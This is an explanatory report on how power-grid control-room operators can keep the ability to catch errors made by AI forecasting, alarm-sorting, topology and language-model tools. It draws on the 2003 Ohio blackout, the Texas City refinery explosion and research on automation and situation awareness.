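# Keeping control-room operators able to catch AI errors in power grids

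## What grid operators do and where AI enters the control room

A transmission grid carries electricity at high voltage from power stations, wind farms and solar parks to the local networks that supply homes and factories. The company responsible for the grid runs it from a control room staffed day and night. The industry calls this company a transmission system operator, but the people on shift there are also called operators. Here, "operator" means the person on shift, who has to catch errors, and "grid company" means the employer.

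Over the past few years, grid companies have begun to give operators software built with artificial intelligence. Some programs forecast demand, and others sort alarms or maintenance requests. Decision-support tools analyse the situation and recommend actions, but the operator makes the decision. Operators remain responsible for the result, so they are supposed to notice when the software is wrong and do something else. Their ability to do that, both now and after years of working with such tools, depends first on what their job consists of.

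### A shift in the control room

Generation has to match demand from second to second. The grid's frequency stays at 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America when the two match, falls when demand exceeds generation, and rises when there is too much power. Automatic controls correct small deviations. The operator handles problems too large for them, such as a large power station shutting down without warning or clouds arriving two hours ahead of the forecast. To do this, the operator calls on reserves that the company arranged beforehand.

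Voltage needs separate attention because it varies from place to place. If it falls too far in one area, it can collapse there, and if it rises too far, it damages equipment. Operators correct it by switching devices at substations and asking power stations to adjust their generators.

Each line also has a limit on how much current it can carry, because current heats the metal, which expands and makes the line sag towards whatever is underneath it.

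Lines and transformers also need maintenance, and taking one out of service puts more load on the others, so someone has to check every outage request before the work begins. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) handles hundreds of outages a day. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, staff in several departments there read the requests, search multiple systems for past records, type figures into the grid software and run calculations. A mistake in this process may not show until the day of the work, when the operators on shift have to run a weaker grid than the plan assumed.

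Restoring the grid after a blackout is the rarest task, and most operators know it only from exercises. They start with power stations that can start without outside power, energise a few lines, and reconnect customers in small blocks so that generation and demand stay balanced.

### One overloaded line

A slide about the operator's job in *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) reduces reliability to one question: what happens if something goes wrong? Grid companies answer it by calculating whether the grid meets the N-1 rule, which requires it to survive the loss of any single element. N stands for everything in service, and N-1 for everything but one. Under this rule, a line can be a problem even while it is running well below its limit.

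Line A, an invented example, has a limit of 100 megawatts. On a sunny morning, solar parks are sending power through an area that used to consume more than it produced. Instruments at both ends of the line measure the flow. SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) collects those measurements every few seconds and sends commands back to the equipment. SCADA is part of the energy management system (EMS), the software suite operators use to see and control the network. The screen shows 80 megawatts on line A, and there is no alarm.

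Some measuring instruments drift or fail, and some substations have too few of them, so a program called the state estimator computes the most likely state of the whole grid. It searches for the voltages x, meaning the magnitude and phase angle at every point in the network, that minimize the sum of ((zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)², where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) is the value the instrument should show if x were true, and σᵢ is the instrument's typical error. The program can detect and discard a reading that fits badly with all its neighbours.

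Contingency analysis starts from that estimate, simulates the loss of each element in turn, and calculates the resulting flows. Suppose a parallel line, B, carries 60 megawatts, and half of that would shift to line A if B failed. Line A would then carry 80 + 0.5 × 60 = 110 megawatts, 10% over its limit. Although nothing has failed yet, the grid no longer meets the N-1 rule, and the operator has to act now because there may be too little time after B fails.

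One remedy is for the operator to have one plant reduce its output and another, on the far side of the bottleneck, raise its own. If each megawatt shifted this way takes 0.4 megawatts off the flow that A would carry after losing B, clearing the 10-megawatt overload requires shifting 10 / 0.4 = 25 megawatts, and the company pays for the change.

The other remedy is to change the network's layout. The lines in a substation meet at heavy conductors called busbars, and a switch called a busbar coupler joins one busbar to the next. Opening the coupler splits the substation into two electrically separate parts, which changes how power divides among the surrounding lines. This costs almost nothing. But a split that relieves line A may overload line C or leave a town supplied by a single line, so the operator has to run the contingency analysis again on the new layout before sending the command.

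Each of these calculations feeds the next, so a problem early in the chain undermines the later ones, as happened in the hours before the North American blackout of August 2003. The volume of calculation is also growing. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (April 2026) reported that TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, had made its standard security studies at least ten times faster with a new in-house platform, after the workload outgrew its older tools.

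### Four stages at which software can take over

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with automation, divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Software can take over any stage, wholly or in part. At the deciding stage, for instance, a program may list all the options, narrow them to a handful, recommend one, or carry one out unless a person vetoes it in time. The degree of automation is the share of the work that software does across all four stages.

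Grids were heavily but unevenly automated long before the present wave of AI. SCADA systems gather data, which the state estimator and contingency analysis then process. Protective relays disconnect a faulty line within a fraction of a second, too fast for a person to take part. Software also took over some decisions years ago. In market areas such as Texas, a program works out how much most generators should produce. Operators still make most of the judgements in unusual cases, such as which substation to split, whether to let a maintenance crew take a line out of service on a given day, and what to do when the alarms make no sense. AI tools, mostly ones that do analysis, are now starting to play a part in these judgements.

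### What is in use, on trial or still in research

Forecasting is the most developed use of AI in grid operations. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) names demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance jobs as the established uses at utilities. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electric load, had two machine-learning forecasters running by August 2025 (ERCOT, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, 2025). One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts the consumption of large flexible loads. Both update every hour and look two hours, a day and a week ahead. The combined forecast is the average of seven kinds of model, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. Forecasts belong to the analysis stage and don't recommend actions, but much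 later planning depends on them, and a wrong forecast looks the same as a right one until the forecast hour arrives.

ERCOT reported that most of the pricing anomalies it investigated came from faulty inputs to the program that dispatches generators, and that some could go undetected for more than six months under the rule-based checks then in use. It was developing a machine-learning tool to find them sooner.

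Alarm sorting sits between gathering and analysing, since the operator first sees whatever the software ranks highest. These tools are at the trial stage. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) offers a free test version of aLLarMa, a program that ranks alarms by urgency and answers questions about them in plain English. EPRI (2026) lists quicker response among the program's benefits. Choi's slides present a similar alarm dashboard from a US national laboratory.

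The clearest case of AI at the deciding stage is TenneT's GridOptions, which recommends changes to the grid's layout to relieve overloaded lines. *GridOptions Tool*, a 2024 paper by its developers Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a first version for part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations, where cheap land had attracted solar parks and the flows had changed. Operators use it in the evening, when they check whether the next day's grid will be secure. At most three busbar couplers may be open at once. If each substation has one coupler, there are 129 choices of which to open, and each can be combined with different ways of dividing the lines between the busbars and different switching times.

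The software first runs a simplified load-flow calculation for every permitted layout and hour, both with everything in service and with each element removed in turn. It keeps the layouts that stay within limits for long stretches of the day and combines them into day-long strategies, weighing line loading against the amount of switching. It then picks 20 to 30 different strategies, and TenneT's existing commercial program recalculates them in full. The operator gets a table with a row of hours for each strategy, with hours that cross a warning threshold marked in yellow or red. Simple strategies with little switching often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%, enough to bring the invented line A back to about its limit or below.

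TenneT put a more modest version of this into service. New strategies every day took too long to compute and risked overloading the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar layout thoroughly before they can apply it. Viebahn and colleagues therefore based the first deployment on a fixed shortlist. The software tests the same few strategies against each new day's forecast, and TenneT revises the list about once a month after going through the candidates with operators. The operator makes the final choice. The drawback is that the best layout for a given day may not be on the list. The developers also acknowledge that day-ahead data are usually flawed, and they list checking the strategies against live measurements as a future improvement.

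Moving such a tool closer to real time is hard. *Transmission Topology Optimization*, an entry in an Idaho National Laboratory technology guide, describes much the same design, in which a layer on top of the EMS takes the current estimate of the grid's state and offers the operator switching options. Real-time use on a large grid, it says, needs further advances in computation. Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) reached a similar view after a five-month project that it closed in December 2025. It found that the products it reviewed were too slow for use within the day and that their interfaces were too basic for a control room. NESO (2025) describes a programme of work to move the technology from research into operations, where it is not yet in use.

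Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, could in principle choose layouts much faster, but this use is still at the research stage. *Graph Neural Networks for Grid Control*, a project that eventually aims to build a control-room recommender, compares its methods with a solver from the grid companies 50Hertz and TenneT. ERCOT lists reinforcement learning only among possible uses.

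Large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, have come closest to operations in California, where CAISO has been trying out Genie, an assistant from the software company OATI for checking outage requests. Genie consists of several agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps. One scans each request and its free-form notes for operational keywords and flags discrepancies, another searches for similar past outages, and others write nightly summaries for the reviewers. In July 2025 CAISO's staff were testing four agents one at a time because, as an OATI vice-president told Latitude Media, such systems can hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. The staff planned to measure time saved first. This is a reasonable start, but it can't show whether a review got shorter because the software found the right page or because the reviewer stopped reading the others.

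CAISO's chief executive still called the project a pilot at the end of 2025 (Mainzer, 2025, in *ISO 2025 Year in Review*). Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports a conference talk by a CAISO speaker and writes that the agents are live in production, with reviewers keeping the final say. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, which sells the product, so the evidence supports only that the agents were piloted and that the vendor says they are in production.

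Agents that run whole grid studies are at an earlier stage. At RTE, the French grid company, Picault and Goubet (2026) connected a language model to the simulation software that RTE's engineers use (*Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*). The user asks in ordinary words what would happen if a certain line were lost. A planning agent breaks the request into steps for the user to approve, and other agents load the network, set up the contingencies, run the calculation and summarise the violations. In preliminary tests on standard test networks and on grids of RTE's real size, the system completed a multi-step N-1 analysis. Picault and Goubet have not yet measured how often it gets one right, and they list several problems to solve before operational use. The full results are too long for the language model to process, so the software first filters out the less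 pressing limit violations or condenses the data. Users can request the details, but those who read only the summary rely on both the filter and the model. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a comparable research system in the United States.

Grid companies are openly holding back from letting AI act on the grid. After PJM Interconnection, the largest grid company in the United States, held a meeting on AI in October 2026, its chief strategy officer wrote that the company was "not talking about autonomous operation of the grid" and that the operator's discretion mattered more than ever (Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*). Khan sees room for AI in uses including outage planning, forecasting and operator training. PJM's existing tool, HyperQ, reviews applications to connect new power plants, which is office work done away from the control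 desk. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory likewise advise that high-consequence actions may need a manual fallback, and Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, also worry that in the longer run the shift to AI could condition people not to understand the system it depends on.

More AI tools are on the way. In January 2026 the grid company for the US Midwest announced a partnership with Microsoft (Reuters, *Microsoft works with major US electric grid operator*, 2026), and the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support operators in real time (Larson, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, 2026). These are plans and funding rather than working tools. One obstacle to wider use is that AI outputs are uneven or impossible to audit. An expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or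 why. An operator in the middle of a shift is hardly better able to do so.

### Catching an error in four steps

Suppose a day-ahead tool recommends splitting a substation, and its table shows no red all day. The table was based on a forecast with too little sunshine. By 11 a.m. the solar parks are producing far more than expected, and losing line B would now push line A well over its limit.

The operator first has to notice that something is wrong, even though the plan on the screen still looks fine. Then the operator has to understand the grid well enough to judge whether the error is in the recommendation or in a measurement. This takes situation awareness, which means perceiving the present state of the system, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The operator then has to decide to override a tool that has usually been right. Finally, the operator has to find, check and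 carry out a different remedy before line B fails.

An operator who fails at any of these steps will miss the error. If an operator succeeded at each of the four steps 90% of the time, and the steps were independent, they would catch about 66% of errors (0.9⁴).

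## How control-room software fails and what operators can see of it

Whether an operator notices an error depends partly on how the software fails. A frozen screen or a crashed program is obvious, and the operator can use a backup or the telephone. Other failures leave everything looking normal. A failed alarm system looks the same as a working one on a quiet day, and a wrong number looks like a right one. A well-documented silent failure happened in Ohio on the afternoon of 14 August 2003.

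### Ohio, 14 August 2003

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official final report, *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructs that afternoon from computer records, interviews and telephone transcripts. The blackout hit an area with about 50 million people, according to the Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). It began on the network of FirstEnergy, the grid company for the Cleveland and Akron area. MISO, the regional coordinator, was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's grid from outside and warn of problems.

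MISO lost its overview of the grid first. At about 12:15 its state estimator produced a result with too large an error, because its model still included a line that had gone out of service. While looking for the fault, an analyst switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes. The analyst corrected the model and had a good result by 13:00, but forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch.

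MISO's staff discovered this at about 14:40, but the estimator still failed. Another line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree at 14:02 and tripped (its protective relays had disconnected it), and the model did not include this change either. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that the line was the problem, but a MISO operator replied, wrongly, that it was in service. The engineer spent the next 20 minutes trying to get a solution on that assumption, until a call to PJM, the neighbouring coordinator, confirmed that the line was out.

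FirstEnergy's alarm failure was harder to see. One of its large generating units, Eastlake 5, had shut down at 13:31, so more power had to reach Cleveland over long lines. The last valid alarm came in at 14:14, and the alarm program then stalled on a single event while new data piled up behind it. No further alarm sounded, appeared on a screen or reached the printed log, and the EMS had no function to warn operators that its alarms had failed. The rest of the system kept collecting valid measurements.

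At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed. Its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's IT staff, who did not tell the operators. Screens that normally refreshed within three seconds took up to 59 seconds. By 15:08 the IT staff had restarted the main server, seen that all its processes were running and concluded that they had fixed it. The alarm program was still stalled, but nobody asked the control room whether alarms were arriving.

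Meanwhile, at 15:05, the 345-kilovolt Harding-Chamberlin line had hit an overgrown tree and tripped while carrying only 44% of its rated load. The investigators later simulated more than 800 possible failures just before the trip and found none that would have broken a limit. After the trip, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct this, but its operators did not know there was a problem. A second line, Hanna-Juniper, hit a tree at 15:32. Its loss pushed a third, Star-South Canton, from about 82% to 120% of its normal rating. That line had touched a tree and reconnected earlier in the afternoon, but at 15:41 it tripped and did not reconnect.

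At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm, a FirstEnergy operator told the IT staff that nothing seemed to be updating and added, "I think we've got something seriously sick." NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a separate investigation by the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, gives the delay as more than 90 minutes. One operator's log has an entry about lost alarms beside the time 14:14, but the Task Force could not establish whether the operator wrote it then or later.

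Smaller lines were now overloading and failing one after another. The investigators' simulations indicated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customer load around Cleveland and Akron could have averted the wider blackout, though they cautioned that by 15:46 it may already have been too late. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme for disconnecting customers and did not do it manually. At 16:06 the Sammis-Star line tripped, and no one could stop the failure from spreading.

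Accounts differ on when MISO's tools recovered. According to the opening summary of the Task Force's chapter, the estimator was mostly out of action until 15:34. In the detailed chronology in the same chapter, a manually started contingency analysis succeeded at 15:41, and full automatic operation returned by 16:04. NERC says automatic contingency analysis returned only after the blackout. The detailed chronology is the most convincing because it traces the repair step by step. In every account, FirstEnergy had already lost two of the three lines by the time the tools recovered.

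### Why the clues did not add up

FirstEnergy's operators received many warnings. The Task Force drew these from the transcripts:

| Time | What reached the control room | What the operators made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 14:19–14:25 | Callers reported that three remote terminals had failed | They did not connect this with the alarms |
| 14:32 | Scheduling staff found that totals on the EMS pages did not update | The same |
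| 14:32 | American Electric Power (AEP), the neighbouring grid company, reported that Star-South Canton had tripped and reconnected | They had seen nothing, and let the matter drop after a worried conversation at 14:51 |
| 15:19 | AEP called again with confirmation from equipment at its end | No alarm had come in, so they saw no problem |
| 15:35–15:36 | Two power stations and another FirstEnergy control centre reported voltage spikes and disturbances | Something was wrong, but probably on somebody else's system |
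| 15:36 | MISO warned of an overload that would follow if Hanna-Juniper failed | Neither side knew at the start of the call that it had already failed |
| 15:45 | A tree-trimming crew reported a fault, but named the wrong line | They could see power flowing on the line that the crew named |

Most of these reports had an innocent explanation when considered on their own. At 15:20, AEP itself decided to treat part of its own evidence as a fluke. The operators checked each report against their alarm screens, which would have been sensible on an ordinary day. But because the alarms had failed, the check gave the same result every time, no matter how many calls came in.

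The lack of alarms was a clue, since on a typical day, according to NERC, scores of routine alarms would have printed over those 90 minutes. Another clue was the paper charts in the control room, which kept rolling while their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. The investigators found no sign that any operator had reported the flat lines, although someone used the word "flatlining" in a recorded call at 15:01.

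No single operator had all the clues. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from the transmission operators, and each kept a separate handwritten log. The control room had no wall map board showing which lines were out, and the operators had never trained on a simulator for such an emergency. NERC judged that poor communication among the operators added to the confusion but did not cause the blackout. It gave more weight to the IT staff's failure to tell the operators that the alarms were dead. If the operators had known, they could have found the Harding-Chamberlin outage shortly after 15:05 on displays that still worked, and they would have had more reason to believe their callers.

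### A wrong reading at Texas City

In Ohio, the operators trusted an absence of alarms. At BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005, they trusted a number. They were restarting a unit after maintenance and pumping liquid into a distillation tower 170 feet (52 metres) tall. The only level instrument covered a five-foot span near the bottom, and the night crew had already filled the tower past the top of it. After a misunderstanding about which storage tanks were full, the valve that should have let liquid out stayed shut for most of the morning. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), in its final report of 2007, compared the reading with the true level:

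| Time | Level on the screen | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 8.65 ft | 67 ft |
| 11:50 | 8.4 ft | 98 ft |
| 12:42 | 8.0 ft | 140 ft |
| 13:04 | 7.9 ft | 158 ft |

At 13:14 liquid overflowed into the pipework at the top. Six minutes later a vapour cloud exploded, killing people in and around nearby trailers.

The wrong reading was plausible because the operator at the control board expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, and the reading showed it falling. A separate backup alarm, set at about 7.9 feet, never sounded, which the operator took as confirmation. Another high-level alarm, tied to the faulty instrument, had been active since the night, but crews routinely overfilled the tower during start-ups and expected to see it. The sight glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to read. The instrument had been calibrated using data sheets that had probably not been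 updated since 1975, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* reported. Staff had told supervisors before the start-up that the instrument needed repair, but the supervisors had postponed the work.

The operator could still have checked the level by comparing inflow with outflow. Liquid had been flowing in for about three hours with almost none going out, so the level had to be rising. But the control system showed the two flows on different screens and did not calculate the difference. A better display might not have been enough, because the CSB also concluded that fatigue had probably impaired the operator, who had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. Still, this check did not depend on the broken instrument, whereas FirstEnergy's operators kept going back to the failed alarm system.

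### How often the software goes down

Grid software fails often, but the failures rarely interrupt the power supply. Between October 2013 and April 2019, grid companies reported 521 losses of energy management system (EMS) functions under a largely voluntary scheme, or about 93 a year. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) reports 88 in 2018, 74 in 2019 and 58 in 2020. The median outage lasted about an hour. None of the outages in those three years led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply.

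The decline may reflect less reporting rather than fewer failures. A rule that took effect in April 2019 made clear that companies had to report only a complete loss of monitoring or control lasting at least 30 minutes. Reported losses of state estimation and contingency analysis, which are partial failures, were 60% lower in 2020 than in 2018. NERC thinks companies now read the rule as not requiring such reports. Losses of SCADA, by contrast, rose from 24 in 2019 to 30 in 2020. The statistics are therefore now least reliable for failures like MISO's in 2003, when data still arrived but the analysis did not work.

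ReliabilityFirst's *Situational Awareness*, a web page from one of NERC's regional bodies, mentions 99.99% uptime for these systems, which would allow about 53 minutes of downtime a year. It adds that the systems also have to be accurate. Uptime does not measure accuracy, because a system can give wrong answers while it is running.

### Errors that AI adds

AI tools can crash like any other software, but more of their errors look plausible. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI agents for power grids and three other engineering fields. The hazards it lists include conditions that differ from the training data, gaps in the specification, missing information and small errors that build up over a long task. Some of these would be much easier for an operator to see than others.

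A model trained on past data may have to handle a grid state unlike any in that data, such as a heatwave during an unusual combination of outages. A state estimator that cannot fit its measurements fails visibly, as MISO's did. A neural network normally returns a number for any input, and a wrong number may look plausible. A growing gap between forecast and measured values reveals a forecast error, but late. Disagreement between models can warn operators earlier, but averaging can hide it. If six of the seven models in an average like ERCOT's predicted 1,000 megawatts and one predicted 1,700, the average would be an unremarkable 1,100. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because models trained on the same history can all be wrong at the same time.

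Developers can also have the software check whether it is still operating under the conditions it is meant for. Al-Refai and colleagues point to ISO 21448, a safety standard under which developers define those conditions, detect when the system has left them and switch it to a safe fallback. If the detection works, the operator would see a warning instead of a number that looks reliable but may be wrong.

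A tool may also calculate correctly from an incorrect model of the grid. In the earlier example, losing line B would put 110 megawatts on line A, 10 over its limit. Suppose a third parallel line is out of service but the tool's network model still includes it. Without the third line, 80% of B's 60 megawatts would shift to A, which already carries 80, for a total of 128. The tool recommends a remedy that takes 10 megawatts off A and appears to solve the problem, but A would still be 18 megawatts over its limit if B were lost.

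MISO had this problem in 2003 with a simpler program that monitored important groups of lines. The program took its outage data from a database that companies did not have to update in real time, so it still counted the Harding-Chamberlin line as in service. NERC found that with current data, the program would have shown the danger of losing Hanna-Juniper as early as 15:10, 22 minutes before that line tripped. An operator can catch such an error by comparing the tool's network diagram with live measurements. A line shown as connected but carrying no power is suspicious. A second program helps only if it does not use the same faulty model.

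A missing constraint is harder to spot because every number may be right. An optimiser may recommend a layout that leaves a town on a single line unless someone has added a constraint against it. A limit can also be present but too loose. FirstEnergy accepted voltages down to 90% of nominal, while the Task Force concluded that 95% was the proper minimum for the Cleveland and Akron area. Shortly before the third line tripped, the voltage at the Star substation was 91.7% in the investigators' simulation. A program using FirstEnergy's limit would have marked that as acceptable, and repeating the calculation would not have revealed the error. The operator would have had to see which limits the program applied and know that the voltage limit was too low for this part of the grid.

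Language models can miscopy results or invent them. A power-flow program may correctly calculate a loading of 119%, and the model's summary may give it as 91% or include a line that was never in the study. The operator can't see the mistake from the wording of the summary. Opening the original results would reveal it, but that takes time and makes the summary less useful. Omissions are harder to catch because there is no false figure to look up. When an agent carries out several steps, the error may also occur well before the summary. The agent might load yesterday's network file, run the calculation correctly and report the result accurately. Only a record of the steps, with the name and time of the file, would show the operator what had happened. Al-Refai and colleagues warn against accepting an explanation that merely makes a result sound reasonable, and ask for evidence that a person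 can test.

Little is known yet about how often grid agents make such errors. RTE's research system has no measured error rate yet, and Al-Refai and colleagues identify the lack of standardised trustworthiness tests as a gap in all four fields. Even a low rate could matter in a long task. If an agent had a hypothetical 1% chance of error at each step, independent of the other steps, and never corrected its errors, about 10% of its ten-step studies would contain a mistake (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Without a measured rate for the tool they use, operators can't tell how much checking it needs.

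### What counts as an automation failure

Researchers disagree about how much of this to call automation failure. In 2023 Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a classification that widened the term. According to *Framing Automation and Human Error* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024), it sorts errors by the visible symptoms of design problems, to help people design training scenarios. Sorting by symptoms suits operators, who see the symptom before anyone knows the cause. It is less helpful when the symptom is that something is missing, as with FirstEnergy's alarms.

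Van Paassen and colleagues offer a complementary scheme based on an older distinction between practised skill, following rules and reasoning from knowledge. In those terms, FirstEnergy's operators had rules for overloads and low voltages but did not know that the rules applied. They needed to reason from knowledge to work out from scattered reports that the alarm program had failed.

Other replies question where the failure is. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024), which draws on aviation, emphasizes whether the display shows what the automation is doing, including when the automation works as designed and an accident still follows. MISO's monitoring program is a good example, because it did its job on old data and its users had no adequate warning of how old the data were. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*,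 places failures in a larger system of many people and machines. That system would include FirstEnergy's IT staff, who knew about the servers, as well as the operators, who did not. NERC's investigators took a similar position in 2004, when they refused to list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and looked instead to the decisions of people and organisations.

The term "automation failure" becomes less specific as its definition widens. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses the limits of the concept as the boundaries of the system expand, and sees benefits in keeping several definitions. Chiou argues that a classification may not directly show how to prevent failures, but could help people identify hazards when they test a system.

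That practical use is a good reason for control rooms to prefer a broad definition of failure. An instructor who counts only breakdowns as failures will freeze screens and crash servers in exercises. With the broader definition, the instructor would also stop the alarms without telling anyone, or have a program that is working normally recommend a grid layout that meets every limit it checks but leaves a town supplied by a single line.

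## What automation does to operators' awareness and to their handling of failures

To doubt a plausible number, an operator must compare it with something else, such as a second instrument or a sense of what the grid should be doing at that hour. In August 2003, FirstEnergy's operators still had working displays, but their situation awareness (their picture of the grid) was out of date. Researchers have disputed for decades whether automation weakens situation awareness and whether operators then handle failures worse.

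### What awareness consists of

In 1995 Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how people work with complex systems, published the account of situation awareness that most later research uses. It has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. In the earlier example of line A, perception means seeing that A carries 80 megawatts and the parallel line B carries 60. Comprehension means realising that losing B would put 110 megawatts on A, which has a limit of 100. Projection means expecting the flow to keep rising until midday, so that a remedy big enough at 10 a.m. will be too small by noon.

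An operator can have all the facts and still miss what they mean together, as happened at Texas City with the inflow and outflow readings.

In the same year, Endsley and Kiris published a well-known demonstration of the out-of-the-loop problem. They gave people a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules, and varied how much control people kept over the decisions. When the program failed, people with low awareness took longer to decide for themselves. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working something out to passively watching.

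The same could happen in a grid control room. An operator who works out a switching plan by hand has to look up the flows, planned outages and weather, and so learns the state of the grid, but one who gets the plan from a tool can accept it without looking up any of these.

Automation could also improve awareness, since an operator who no longer has to copy figures between systems has more time to study the grid. Endsley and David Kaber found higher awareness under high automation in an experiment published in 1999. But this advantage tends to disappear when operators have other tasks competing for the time saved, as control-room operators do.

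### How researchers measure it

Much of the dispute is about how to measure situation awareness. In the situation awareness rating technique (SART), people fill in ten rating scales after a task, usually from 1 to 7. Three scales cover the demands of the situation (D), four cover the attention the person could supply (S), and three cover how well the person understood what was going on (U). The score is U − (D − S).

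A hypothetical operator in Ohio at 15:30 on the day of the blackout sees a quiet alarm screen and gives ratings that add up to D = 6, S = 18 and U = 17, for a score of 29. A second operator has begun to worry about the phone calls and gives D = 17, S = 20 and U = 9, for a score of 12. The second operator is closer to the truth but scores much lower, because people can't lower their own ratings for things they don't know they have missed.

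In the situation present assessment method (SPAM), researchers question operators while they work, with their displays still in view. A researcher might ask which line would overload if line B failed, and note whether the answer is right and how long it takes. An operator who knows where to look can do well without having memorised the answer. The drawback is that the question may prompt a check that the operator would not otherwise have made.

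In Endsley's situation awareness global assessment technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation without warning and blank the screens. Operators then answer questions about the state of the system, and researchers compare the answers with the simulator's records. This is more objective than a self-rating, but it interrupts the work. It also relies on memory, and operators don't normally need to memorise figures that are on their screens.

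### The lumberjack hypothesis

In a talk at NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, the psychologist Christopher Wickens (2021) compares automation to a tree: "The higher the tree, the harder it falls." His lumberjack hypothesis predicts that a higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails, because people have lost situation awareness.

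Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), give the example of software that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. Surgeons with a highly automated version should be faster and more accurate than those with a simpler one while the software works, but should do worse than them when it makes an error.

If the hypothesis is right, the value of a tool depends on how often it fails and how much worse the failures get. Suppose that, compared with working by hand, a grid tool saves €1,000 each evening its advice is right and costs an extra €1 million each evening it is wrong. The tool would save money overall only if it were wrong on fewer than about one evening in 1,000.

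The main evidence for the hypothesis comes from Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, who published a meta-analysis of 18 studies in 2014. Each study varied the degree of automation and measured performance on the automated task, along with either awareness before an unexpected failure or performance after it. In Wickens and colleagues' summary, more automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also lower awareness and worse performance after a failure.

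The method shows the direction of these effects better than their size. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the degrees of automation and the results within each study, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. They gave two results different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant.

A study with three degrees of automation has three pairs to compare. If the highest degree did significantly worse than each of the others, and those two tied, two pairs count against automation and none in favour. The coefficient is (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) = −0.82, where 3 is the number of pairs that differ in automation and 2 the number that differ in result. A coefficient of 1 means that every increase in automation brought a significant improvement, even if each improvement was tiny. The coefficient doesn't provide a figure like the €1 million in the example.

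The participants were also mostly students. Jamieson and Skraaning note in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) that only four of the 18 studies included anyone else, and they report the coefficients for those four. For airline pilots, the coefficient for routine performance was 1, the maximum. For military personnel planning drone routes, it was −0.82, the opposite of the prediction. For a second group of military personnel, the coefficients for routine performance and awareness were both zero, and for air traffic controllers all six coefficients were zero.

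Jamieson and Skraaning read the zeros as a lack of evidence for the hypothesis in complex work. But a zero can also come from a study too small to produce a significant difference. The drone study had six participants, and the other military study had three for each level of automation. In 2005, Metzger and Parasuraman tested 20 air traffic controllers with a tool that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the tool was unreliable, the controllers tended to do better by hand than with it. The p-value was 0.14, meaning a difference at least that large would occur about 14% of the time if the tool had no effect. The ranking method turns a trend like that into a tie. The trend is weak evidence, but it comes from experienced professionals using a tool that itself failed.

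### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of the Norwegian institute behind the Halden nuclear research programme, then published a test of the hypothesis with professionals. The data came from a 2002 Halden experiment, run for other purposes in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews of licensed operators each worked through four scenarios, carrying out a procedure once by hand and once with each of three increasing levels of support from a computerised procedure system.

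Every scenario started with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief system. For about half an hour, the crew opened and closed 16 pilot valves and checked that the corresponding relief valves closed again. One relief valve stuck open. The best response, closing the block valve on the same line, was far from obvious, and some crews never found it.

A leak, an electrical fault or a pump failure then disturbed the plant and activated the relief system. The crew had to close the block valve quickly, before the plant lost coolant and its temperature fell too fast. Later the reactor shut down automatically, and the stuck valve caused the same problem again.

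The main results appeared in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). More automation did not make the crews handle the failure any worse, and their measured awareness went up. The statistics are in a set of slides from the previous year, Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*:

| Measure | Change with more automation | Test result |
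|---|---|---|
| Response time | None detected | Not significant |
| Task performance | None detected | Not significant |
| Workload | None detected | Not significant |
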